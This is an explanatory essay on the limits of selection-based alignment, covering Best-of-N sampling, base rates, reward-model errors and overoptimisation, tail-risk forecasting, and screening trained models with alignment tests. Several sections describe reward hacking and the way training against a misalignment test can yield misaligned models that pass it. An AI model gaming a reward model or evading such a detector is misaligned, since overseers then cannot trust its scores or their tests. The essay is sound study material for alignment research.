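# How far selection-based alignment can go when the desired behaviour is rare

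## Generators, selectors and rare behaviour

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. In one family of methods, the developer leaves the trained system unchanged, generates many candidate outputs and keeps only those that show the desired behaviour. Selection can only return outputs that the system has produced. How far can it go when the system rarely produces the desired behaviour, and at what point does the system itself have to change?

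A language model is a program that generates text one piece, or token, at a time, choosing each token at random according to a list of probabilities. Suppose a developer wants a model to admit when it failed to finish a task, but on a certain prompt it does so only once in 10,000 tries on average and otherwise invents a result. If the developer draws 30,000 answers, at least one will very probably be honest, but with ordinary tests, finding an honest answer is harder than generating one.

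### The basic terms

A *generator* produces candidates. It can be a language model, a training recipe that yields a somewhat different model on each run, a body of text, or a population of plants. Its *proposal distribution* gives the probability of each possible candidate. The *base rate*, p, is the probability that one draw shows the desired behaviour, which is 1/10,000 in the example. A *selector* scores candidates, or accepts and rejects them. It can be a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people will prefer), a suite of software tests, a human reader, or a breeder.

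*Best-of-N* means drawing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. *Rejection sampling* means drawing until a candidate passes the selector's test. *Filtering* means removing the items that fail a test from an existing collection. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes ranking candidates against each other from accepting or rejecting each one on its own. The difference matters when good candidates are rare, because best-of-N ranks candidates and so always returns one, even if all N are bad, whereas rejection sampling can return nothing.

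The term "rejection sampling" is used in more than one sense. Lambert's *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of a textbook on training models from human preferences, uses it for a longer procedure, in which developers score a model's answers and then fine-tune the model (train it further) on the best ones, which changes the generator. Lambert notes that best-of-N involves the same generating and scoring but leaves the model unchanged. Rejection sampling in the narrower, statistical sense also ends with the accepted candidate, without further training.

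A single round of selection therefore cannot change the p it starts from. In *cumulative selection*, the survivors of each round shape the next round's candidates, so p can rise. For example, suppose a behaviour needs 20 independent features, each of which appears in half of all candidates. All 20 appear together about once in a million draws, so a single round needs about 3 million draws to be fairly sure of finding them. Cumulative selection can instead fix one feature per round. The selector checks nine candidates and keeps one that has the next feature, and the next nine inherit every feature fixed so far. Twenty such rounds use 180 draws and succeed 96% of the time. This works only if the selector can recognise partial progress and the next candidates inherit it.

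### Supply: how many draws it takes

Each draw fails to show the behaviour with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one good candidate is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that at least one of N independent draws shows a behaviour of probability p is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 95% gives N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the developer needs about 3/p draws. That means 299 draws at p = 1%, 29,956 at one in 10,000, and about 3 million at one in a million. Drawing only 1/p candidates gives about a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

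The p in this formula applies to a single prompt. Using an average over many prompts overstates the chance that a set of draws contains the desired behaviour. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 mathematics problems. The model's average solve rate is 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The figure calculated from the measured solve rates of individual problems is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. These hard problems need far more than ten tries, and extra tries on the easy ones are wasted.

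The formula also gives an upper bound on p when n draws produce no success. Any p for which (1 − p)^n falls below 5% is implausible, so p is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 of their own patients. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, calculate the exact bound for a language model that fails a question 8,192 times in a row. Its success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, or about one in 2,700. Finding no successes is therefore weak evidence that a model is incapable. The model in the example, which gives one honest answer in 10,000, would produce no successes in a 1,000-draw test about nine times out of ten.

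The same arithmetic applies when developers test for behaviour they do not want. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3 million failures per billion queries. To get partly around this limit, Jones and colleagues measure the probability of the bad output for every query, even when no bad output appears, and extrapolate from the largest of these probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. The method assumes that the tail of the distribution has a regular shape, and they warn that the forecasts can be sensitive to the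 particular evaluation set.

### Recognition: what an accepted candidate is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use here in terms of odds, meaning the number of good candidates for each bad one:

odds after passing = p/(1 − p) × (share of good candidates that pass)/(share of bad candidates that pass)

The last fraction is the selector's *likelihood ratio*. A selector that passes 90% of good candidates and 1% of bad ones has a likelihood ratio of 90. If p is one in 10,000, selection raises the odds that a candidate is good from 1:9,999 to 90:9,999, so about 0.9% of the accepted candidates are good. For example, a million draws contain 100 good candidates and 999,900 bad ones, and the selector passes 90 of the good ones and 9,999 of the bad ones.

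More draws do not help, because good and bad acceptances grow in proportion. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates. Let s be the probability that a draw passes, and a the probability that it passes and is also good. The system then returns a good candidate with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The bracket approaches 1 as N grows, so success levels off at a/s, the 0.9% from Bayes' rule. In the example s is about 1%, and 300 draws already bring success to 0.85%. The supply rule requires another 29,700 draws, which raise success to 0.89%.

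For half of the accepted candidates to be good, the likelihood ratio has to be (1 − p)/p, or roughly 1/p.

| Base rate | Draws for a 95% chance of a good candidate | Good share of accepted candidates, likelihood ratio 90 | Likelihood ratio at which half are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 48% | 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 0.9% | 9,999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 0.009% | 999,999 |

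Nearly all of the improvement must come from rejecting bad candidates. Passing every good candidate instead of 90% of them would only raise the ratio of good to bad pass rates from 90 to 100. To reach 9,999, a selector that still passes 90% of good candidates must cut the share of bad candidates it passes from 1% to 0.009%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) similarly concludes that the false-alarm rate limits software that detects computer break-ins.

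Combining two tests with a ratio of 90 each would give a ratio of 8,100 if their mistakes were independent, but often they are not. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of the eight language models used as judges. A majority vote over repeated judgements can even make the accepted candidates worse, if it multiplies the false acceptances by a larger factor than the true ones. The judges in that analysis met this condition on the mathematics benchmark, but not on a set of science questions.

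Bayes' rule predicts that more of a selector's accepted answers will be wrong when correct answers are rarer, and checks on real selectors agree. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts re-marked mathematics answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. They found 28% of the accepted answers wrong where two attempts were enough to get one, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Hard problems may also attract more convincing mistakes, so the base rate may not fully explain the increase. Two language models re-marked the hardest group and rejected only 24% and 13% of the answers, so developers can badly overrate a selector if they use another selector to measure it.

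Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming. The less accurate a model was on a single try, the more often its programs that passed the original tests failed a more thorough set. Many of the weaker models could not match one answer from GPT-4o, a stronger model, however many programs were sampled and checked with the same tests.

When a selector gives scores, the likelihood ratio can differ at every score. Best-of-N with a large N depends on the ratio at the top of the scale, where a reward model's errors are most harmful. Proof checkers, which are programs that verify each step of a formal mathematical proof, are at the other extreme. Stroebl and colleagues treat them as selectors with no false positives, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. The only remaining limit is then how often the generator produces a valid proof. If a checker misses some valid proofs, the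 developer only needs more draws. For example, a checker that passes 90% of valid proofs requires 3/(0.9p) draws.

### Hard and practical ceilings

If the base rate p of the desired behaviour is exactly zero, a single round of selection fails however many samples the developer draws. In practice, it can also fail when p is above zero but too small for the number of samples the developer can draw, or too small for the selector to pick out the behaviour reliably. These two thresholds can differ widely. Drawing 10,000 samples reliably yields at least one example of a behaviour with a base rate of 0.03%, but a selector with a likelihood ratio of 90 needs a base rate of 1.1% before half of what it accepts is good. Between those two rates, drawing more samples doesn't help, because it doesn't raise the expected proportion of accepted samples that are good.

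The limits that language models run into are mostly practical. Their output layer normally uses a function called softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities and gives every token a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues observe that every finite response the generation rules permit therefore has some probability, although many correct responses are so improbable that sampling will in effect never find them. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Since p is the total probability of all good responses, it can be much larger than the probability of any one of them, but it can still be too small for sampling to work in practice.

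A behaviour can also seem absent when it is only rare. Wu and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a set of dice problems. It solved none of them with one try per problem, 54% with 2,048 tries, and all of them with 8,192.

Some outputs have a probability of exactly zero, in some cases because of the settings developers use when they sample from a model. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities, but *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it leaves every token possible. Truncation does exclude tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) describes the excluded tokens as unreachable. A length limit also rules out any answer that needs more room. No amount of sampling can produce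 these outputs while the settings are in place, but the developer can change the settings without retraining the model.

A strict limit on what selection can achieve in one round may not hold over many rounds. If the generator can produce intermediate steps, and each selected step changes what it generates next, a candidate that was impossible at the start can become possible later.

### Why breeders' records are useful

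Plant and animal breeders practised cumulative selection long before anyone tried it on software. The population is their generator, each offspring is a draw, and the breeder is the selector, who measures the offspring and decides which of them reproduce. In long-running experiments, sometimes lasting decades, researchers recorded which trait they selected for, how strictly they selected and how the average changed in each generation. AI has no records of comparable length. Geneticists can also compare their records with theory, starting with the breeder's equation, which predicts one generation's progress from the strength of selection and the heritability of the trait (the share of its variation that offspring inherit predictably). This helps them test, when progress stops, whether the population ran out of useful variation or something else was responsible. The comparison with AI fits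 better where developers retrain a model on its own selected output than it does for Best-of-N, which leaves the model unchanged. Sexual reproduction also shuffles the genes of two parents, and ordinary fine-tuning has no equivalent step. A population can also lose a gene variant completely, leaving it with a probability of zero until mutation or an outside cross restores it, whereas softmax would have left it a small probability.

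## Picking the best of many answers from one language model

Best-of-N doesn't change the language model, but it changes the distribution of answers that reach the user. An exact formula for the new distribution shows how much more common N draws can make a rare behaviour when the selector's scores are right, and helps explain why extra draws can do harm when some scores are wrong.

### The distribution that Best-of-N produces

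Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the formula by placing the possible answers on a line from 0 to 1. They assume that the number of possible answers is finite and that no two have the same score. The answers run from the lowest score to the highest, and each takes up a stretch of the line as long as its probability. Drawing one answer from the model is then equivalent to picking a random point on the line, with every position equally likely, and returning the answer whose stretch contains it. Best-of-N picks N points and returns the answer under the rightmost one. The rightmost point lies to the left of a position t only if all N points do, which has probability t^N. If an answer's stretch runs from a to b, Best-of-N therefore returns that answer with probability

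b^N − a^N

A toy model has three possible answers with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best, so the cumulative probabilities are 0.3, 0.9 and 1. Picking the best of N = 4 samples returns the best answer with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%, the middle one with probability 65% and the worst with probability 0.8%. In general, if the model gives the top-scoring answer with probability p, that answer is selected with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance of drawing it at least once.

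Because a and b are at most 1, b^N − a^N is at most N(b − a). Best-of-N can therefore multiply the probability of an answer, or of a class of answers, by at most N. A behaviour with a base rate of one in 10,000 appears in at most 1% of outputs at N = 100, even with a perfect selector.

### How far the output moves from the model's own

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the usual measure of how far selection has moved the output. Let π(y) be the probability of answer y under the model and q(y) its probability under Best-of-N. The divergence is the average of

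log(q(y)/π(y))

over answers drawn from Best-of-N, with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Developers watch it because a small divergence suggests that selection has preserved the model's other abilities.

If every single answer is very improbable, its stretch of the line is very short, and q(y)/π(y) is close to N × u^(N−1), where u is the position of the rightmost point. The average of log u for the rightmost of N random points is −1/N. The divergence is then

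log N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression, which many earlier papers treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. They show how loose it can be using a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and a selector that prefers 1. Best-of-N returns 0 only when all N draws are 0, which has probability 1/2^N. Selection can at most return 1 every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, whereas the formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000.

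The formula fails when N is large enough for the model to produce its best answer many times. In another of their examples, the best of five answers has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The divergence levels off early, once Best-of-N nearly always finds the best of the four common answers. It rises again as N approaches 10,000 and the rare answer starts to appear. A developer who stopped at the plateau would wrongly conclude that a larger N could not improve the answers.

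Another common measure is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the selector scores the Best-of-N answer above an ordinary answer from the same model, with ties counting as half. It cannot exceed N/(N + 1). The ordinary answer and the N candidates are N + 1 draws from the same model, so each is equally likely to score highest, and the ordinary answer wins with probability 1/(N + 1). Ties lower the rate further, and in the two-answer example it never rises above 75%.

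Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that Best-of-N achieves essentially the highest win rate possible for a given divergence from the base model. They also fine-tune a model to imitate the Best-of-N distribution with only one draw per answer. But even when the selected answers win 99% of comparisons, as they can with N = 100, a behaviour with a base rate of one in 10,000 is still missing from 99% of them.

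### The spread of the scores sets the gain

Picking the best answer improves the score more when the scores of the model's answers vary more. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected highest score among N draws is above the average by a number of standard deviations that depends only on N.

| N | Expected highest score, in standard deviations above the average | Upper bound on KL divergence | Upper bound on win rate |
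|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 8.21 | 99.99% |

The maximum of N draws grows roughly as the square root of 2 log N, so each tenfold increase in draws raises it by less than the one before. Going from 10 draws to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.61.

A wider spread helps far more. Suppose the desired behaviour needs a score six standard deviations above the average, which about one draw in a billion reaches. If a different generator has the same average and twice the spread, that score is only three standard deviations above the average, and about one draw in 740 reaches it.

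These gains are in the selector's score. If score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation r, the expected gain in true quality is

r × (standard deviation of true quality) × (expected maximum from the table)

If a selector's scores and the answers' true quality are jointly normal with correlation r, picking the top-scoring answer gains, on average, r times as much quality as a perfect selector would. The breeder's equation has the same form. With r = 0.5, picking from 1,000 answers gains 1.62 standard deviations of quality, barely more than a perfect selector gains from ten. Raising r to 0.6 improves quality about as much as drawing 10,000 answers instead of 1,000.

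### A few large errors can decide the winner

With normal distributions, a poor selector makes extra draws less useful but never harmful. Real selectors can make rare, large mistakes, which correlation barely reflects. Suppose a selector measures quality exactly, except that one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that adds ten standard deviations to its score. The correlation between score and quality is still 0.95, so the formula predicts a gain of 3.1 standard deviations at N = 1,000. The actual gain is 1.52 at N = 10, rises to 2.27 at N = 100 and falls to 1.37 at N = 1,000, where a batch has a 63% chance of containing at least one flawed answer that outscores all the sound ones.

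In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model an answer's score as its true quality plus an independent error, and accept only answers that score above a threshold. Suppose the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the accepted answers then eventually approaches the model's ordinary average, because an extreme score nearly always results from an extreme error. If the errors have a tail that shrinks faster than an exponential, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps growing as the threshold rises.

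For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat Best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. At small N the averages matter most. If a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, going from one draw to two improves accuracy. At large N the upper tails decide. When both kinds of score are normal, and wrong answers have a lower average but a wider spread, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The top wrong score catches up with the top correct score at about

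N = exp( (gap between the averages)² / (2 × (gap between the standard deviations)²) )

With averages two points apart and standard deviations half a point apart, this gives about 3,000 draws. If the averages are only one point apart, it gives seven.

The formula leaves out the base rate, which matters a great deal at practical values of N. Suppose correct and wrong scores have the same spread, and one answer in 1,000 is correct. Among 10,000 draws, about ten answers are correct, and the best of them scores about 1.54 standard deviations above the correct average. The best of the 9,990 wrong answers scores about 3.85 above the wrong average. The correct average must therefore be about 2.3 standard deviations higher than the wrong average for a correct answer to be selected half the time. More draws reduce this required difference, but slowly. Yano and colleagues show that when scores are normally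 distributed, an imperfect selector's failure rate falls only roughly as a power of N, whereas a perfect selector's falls exponentially.

It is still partly an open question how heavy-tailed the scores of real reward models are. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with a reward model called Starling, and the scores looked roughly normal. A direct search for text with unusually high scores found nothing extreme either. But they expect that real errors depend on quality, whereas the favourable theorem requires the two to be independent, and that future reward models could have heavier tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also supports Best-of-N by showing that, for a broad class of tails, including some heavy ones, the score it reaches can grow no faster than a power of log N.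 By contrast, when scores are heavy-tailed, a model trained against a reward model with a KL penalty can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence and no gain in quality.

### Coverage and the limits of any selection method

A better selection rule might avoid these failures. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how well any rule can do if it can only draw answers from a fixed model, score them with an imperfect reward model and look up each answer's probability. They compare the rule with a policy (a distribution over answers) that has higher true quality. The rule's *regret* is how far its average true quality falls below that policy's.

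Their limit depends on two quantities. The *coverage coefficient*, C, is the average of

(probability of the answer under the better policy)/(probability under the model)

over answers drawn from the better policy. Suppose the better policy always shows the desired behaviour and otherwise keeps the model's proportions. Every good answer is then 1/p times as likely as before, so C = 1/p. For the model that admits failure once in 10,000 tries, C is 10,000.

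The other quantity is ε², the reward model's average squared error over answers that the original model produces. Rare answers hardly affect this average. Suppose quality is either 0 or 1, and a reward model scores everything correctly except the honest admission of failure, which it scores 0 instead of 1. Its ε² is only one in 10,000, so it looks almost perfect on a random sample of answers, even though its scores are useless for finding these admissions.

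Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method there is a case in which the regret is at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

For the reward model whose score does not depend on honesty, C × ε² = 1, so this limit is a quarter of the quality scale. N does not appear in the expression, so more sampling cannot lower the limit. The limit is a worst case, and a particular reward model can do much better. If the selector makes no errors, ε is zero and the limit disappears.

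Best-of-N has a weaker guarantee. Leaving out constant factors and a logarithm, and putting quality on a scale from 0 to 1, Huang and colleagues bound its regret by

C/N + √(N × ε²)

The term C/N falls as N grows, because the model is more likely to have produced an answer as good as the better policy's. The term √(N × ε²) grows, because Best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely, so the average squared error can be up to N times as large among selected answers as among ordinary ones.

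If C = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, the bound guarantees nothing at N = 10,000 draws, because the term for the shortage of good answers is already 1. At N = 46,000, the shortage term and the error term are each about 0.22. At N = 1,000,000, the shortage term falls to 0.01, but the error term reaches 1, so the bound again guarantees nothing.

Huang and colleagues construct cases in which regret does rise in proportion to √N, as the growing term allows. The errors in these cases are on answers the model rarely gives, so they barely affect ε², but N draws are enough to produce those answers. They also prove that Best-of-N can fall short of the general limit at every N, because its regret can scale with ε^(2/3), which is larger than ε when ε is small. This gap closes, apart from a logarithm, if no single answer is far more under-represented than the average and the developer picks a good N. Many right-or-wrong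 tasks meet the first condition. Picking N is harder, because the point at which extra draws start to hurt can differ from prompt to prompt, and the developer may have no way to find it.

### A more cautious sampler

Best-of-N uses one number, N, to control both how widely it searches and how far it trusts the highest score. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It has a second setting, β, for which larger values mean more caution. The algorithm has four steps:

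1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find a cut-off λ at which the weights max(0, (score − λ)/β) average exactly 1 across the N answers. Answers below the cut-off get no weight, and above it the weight rises in a straight line with the score.
3. Draw N more answers and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the weight of the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If all N fail, return one further draw without selection.

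For example, suppose 90% of a model's answers score 0.2, 9% score 0.6 and 1% score the maximum of 1.0. With β = 0.01, the cut-off is 0.54. The sampler accepts every answer that scores 1.0, 13% of those that score 0.6 and none that score 0.2. Answers that score 1.0 then make up 46% of the output. Best-of-N with N = 1,000 returns an answer that scores 1.0 more than 99.99% of the time, so if those perfect scores are mistakes, almost every answer it returns is wrongly scored.

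Once N is large enough for the chosen β, drawing more answers no longer changes the sampler's target, so the sampler's guarantee does not weaken. With a suitable β, the sampler's regret matches the general limit up to a constant factor. The developer has to choose β, and the ideal value depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes another pessimistic version of Best-of-N, which tries to take advantage of the possibility that real reward models' errors are not the worst possible ones.

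Poor coverage remains a problem because the guarantee still depends on C. The sampler's protection against false high scores also limits how much it can increase genuine rare behaviour. With scores between 0 and 1, it can make an answer at most about 1/β times as likely as it was. Raising a behaviour from one in 10,000 outputs to half of them requires a β of around 1/5,000 or lower, and at that setting an equally rare scoring mistake can also grow to half of all outputs.

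### Accuracy falls while the score keeps rising

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics word problems. They generated about 20,000 answers per problem from several small open models and used reward models of different strengths to choose among them. The table shows how much selection changed accuracy relative to a single answer, with N = 8,192 for Best-of-N. OASST is the weakest selector, with 1.4 billion parameters, and ARMO is the largest.

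| Generator | OASST, Best-of-N | OASST, pessimistic | ARMO, Best-of-N | ARMO, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12.10% | +4.15% | +63.69% | +53.19% |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.61% | +0.87% | +13.12% | +12.44% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.35% | +5.20% | +30.49% | +29.66% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.06% | +0.25% | +5.87% | +4.79% |

With OASST, drawing thousands of extra answers made every model less accurate than drawing one, and the pessimistic sampler turned this loss into a small gain. With ARMO, the pessimistic sampler brought no benefit and reduced Mistral-7B's improvement. On one problem that Huang and colleagues examined closely, ARMO scored the best correct answer above every wrong one, so Best-of-N was bound to succeed given enough draws. The comparison also favours the pessimistic sampler, which used the best β for each task while Best-of-N used a fixed N. When N was well chosen, the two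 methods performed about equally well.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this kind of decline in 2022 as overoptimisation, and newer models still show it. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) stored 512 answers to each of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems from three models and selected among them with the OASST reward model. The score of the selected answer kept rising with N, but accuracy peaked and then fell. At N = 256, Qwen3.5-4B was 1.50 percentage points less accurate than with a single answer, and Llama-3.2-3B was 0.51 points less accurate. Gemma-2-2B was 4.23 points more accurate, but its gain was at least 4.84 points at a smaller N. With Skywork, a stronger reward model, all three improved at N = 256: Qwen by 3.11 points, Llama by 15.92 and Gemma by 23.71. The decline therefore depends on the reward model, and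 a developer who sees only the scores cannot tell when it begins.

Schweisthal and colleagues try to find a good N from records of one answer per problem, each marked correct or incorrect. Their method reweights these answers by how often Best-of-N would have picked them. Few of the recorded answers score highly enough for a large N to select them, so 3,973 problems carry about as much information at N = 256 as 25 would without reweighting. For Qwen with OASST, where N = 1 is best, choosing the N with the highest estimated accuracy led to a harmful choice in 73% of trials. They reduced this to 14% by choosing an N above 1 only when a lower confidence bound on the improvement was above zero.

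The same problem occurs in robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as N grows, selection increasingly favours actions whose predicted scores are too optimistic. One remedy tested was to choose randomly among 75 candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, instead of always taking the top one. This helped modestly, but no single degree of randomness was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

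### Forecasting how many draws a rare output needs

If a developer knows p for a prompt, the 3/p rule gives the number of draws. But p is hard to measure when it is too small for the behaviour to show up in a sample. For one exact wording, the developer can calculate p from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the wording to appear. This understates the base rate of the behaviour, because many other wordings would count too. Jones and colleagues used this method for most of their forecasts of dangerous outputs. They also measured the probability of a revealing keyword, and in smaller tests they sampled each query hundreds of times.

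They forecast the probability for the most susceptible query among many. They take the ten queries with the highest probabilities in the evaluation set, convert each probability p to −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating these values to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extending the line gives the probability to expect from the top query in a larger set. They use a straight line because extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts this shape for the tails of many distributions.

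In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose queries in the top 1% produce the behaviour with a probability of at least 10^−6, and those in the top 0.1% with a probability of at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the minimum should be about 10^−2.67 (one in 460) for the top 0.01% and 10^−1.78 (one in 60) for the top 0.001%. By the 3/p rule, a query at the 0.1% mark needs 30,000 draws to produce the behaviour reliably. One at the 0.001% mark needs only about 180, though the developer would still have to find that query among 100,000.

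Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Across all tests of dangerous outputs, the forecast for the top query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the converted values. Underestimates are the dangerous error when forecasting harm, but overestimates are worse for a developer searching for a rare good behaviour, because they lead to too few draws. In the smaller tests with repeated sampling, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5.

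They also used the forecasts to choose between generators. With a fixed budget, a tester could generate attack prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or use the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and generate 10 to 100 times fewer. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time. Always choosing the option that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

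Extrapolation can fail in several ways. The line is fitted to ten values, so a few unusual queries can tilt it, and a small evaluation set may not reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds. None of the tests went beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, far less than the increase from evaluation to deployment. The tests also drew evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. If users later write a kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacked, the forecast can fail however carefully the developer measured that set.

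*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a more direct calculation. If a share F of evaluation queries has a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n. This requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it puts the chance at zero for any threshold above the highest risk in the evaluation set. Above that level, only extrapolation can give a useful estimate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the straight-line method of Jones and colleagues but fine-tunes the generating models so that forecasts of their worst failures become more accurate.

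## Screening whole trained models with an alignment test

Developers can also select among whole models by training several, testing each one for alignment and deploying one that passes. The generator is the training process, each draw is a complete training run, and the base rate is the probability that a run produces an aligned model. Each draw costs far more than generating one answer from a trained model, and the selector has to judge how a model will behave in situations nobody has observed.

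### Discarding failures or training against the test

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum (a website for technical discussion of AI alignment), considers a simple case in which a developer has a list of training ideas. A model trained with a random idea from the list has a 10% chance of being aligned. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

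Suppose the developer runs the test only at the end of training, discards any model that fails and starts again with another random idea. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

The developer could instead penalise failing the test during training. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps that improve its score on the training objective. The post assumes that the test is easy to get around, so a small change in weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned. Training will probably make that small change instead of the larger one that would produce an aligned model. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance of alignment stays near 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions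 by arithmetic, but the 10% is only the post's best guess, because the assumptions don't determine which change training will make.

The post compares this to giving a million pounds to a French speaker, using a short translation as the test. If the donor stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, whoever succeeds probably speaks French. But if the donor advertises the sentence and the prize on a poster, anyone can look up the translation, so the winner is no more likely to speak French than any other passer-by.

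In practice, developers usually look at how earlier attempts scored before deciding what to try next, so a test can influence the models even if it is never part of the training objective. The post accepts that developers can overfit to a test in this way, but argues that the problem is much smaller than with direct training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some support for this. AI agents searched for training methods that improved a model's scores on safety benchmarks, with about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor per attempt. The best methods also reduced the targeted failures on a benchmark that the search had not used, in multi-turn behavioural audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Public benchmarks already measure these failures, which include deception and flattery, so the result is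 weaker evidence about misalignment that a model hides.

### What the extra runs cost

In the example, 9% of runs produce an aligned model that passes and another 9% produce a misaligned model that passes. The pass rate is therefore 18%, so the developer needs about 5.6 runs (1/0.18) on average to get a model that passes. If the developer adds a second test of the same quality, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned, and the expected number of runs rises to about 11. The table extends the calculation to a third test and to a base rate of 1%.

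| Independent tests | Chance of alignment, base rate 10% | Expected runs | Chance of alignment, base rate 1% | Expected runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.6 | 8.3% | 9.3 |
| 2 | 90% | 11.1 | 45% | 56 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 13.6 | 88% | 121 |

Even a perfect test would need 10 runs on average at a base rate of 10%, and 100 runs at 1%.

The post's pessimistic case assumes that 1% of trained models are aligned and that aligned models are only twice as likely to pass the test as misaligned ones. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being aligned. To raise that chance to 50%, aligned models would have to be 99 times as likely to pass. In theory, several weak tests could replace a strong one. If each test passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, and the tests are independent, an aligned model is 128 times as likely as a misaligned one to pass seven of seven. A model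 that does so has a 56% chance of being aligned. But more than half of aligned models would fail at least one test, and the developer would need about 118 training runs on average to get one model that passes them all.

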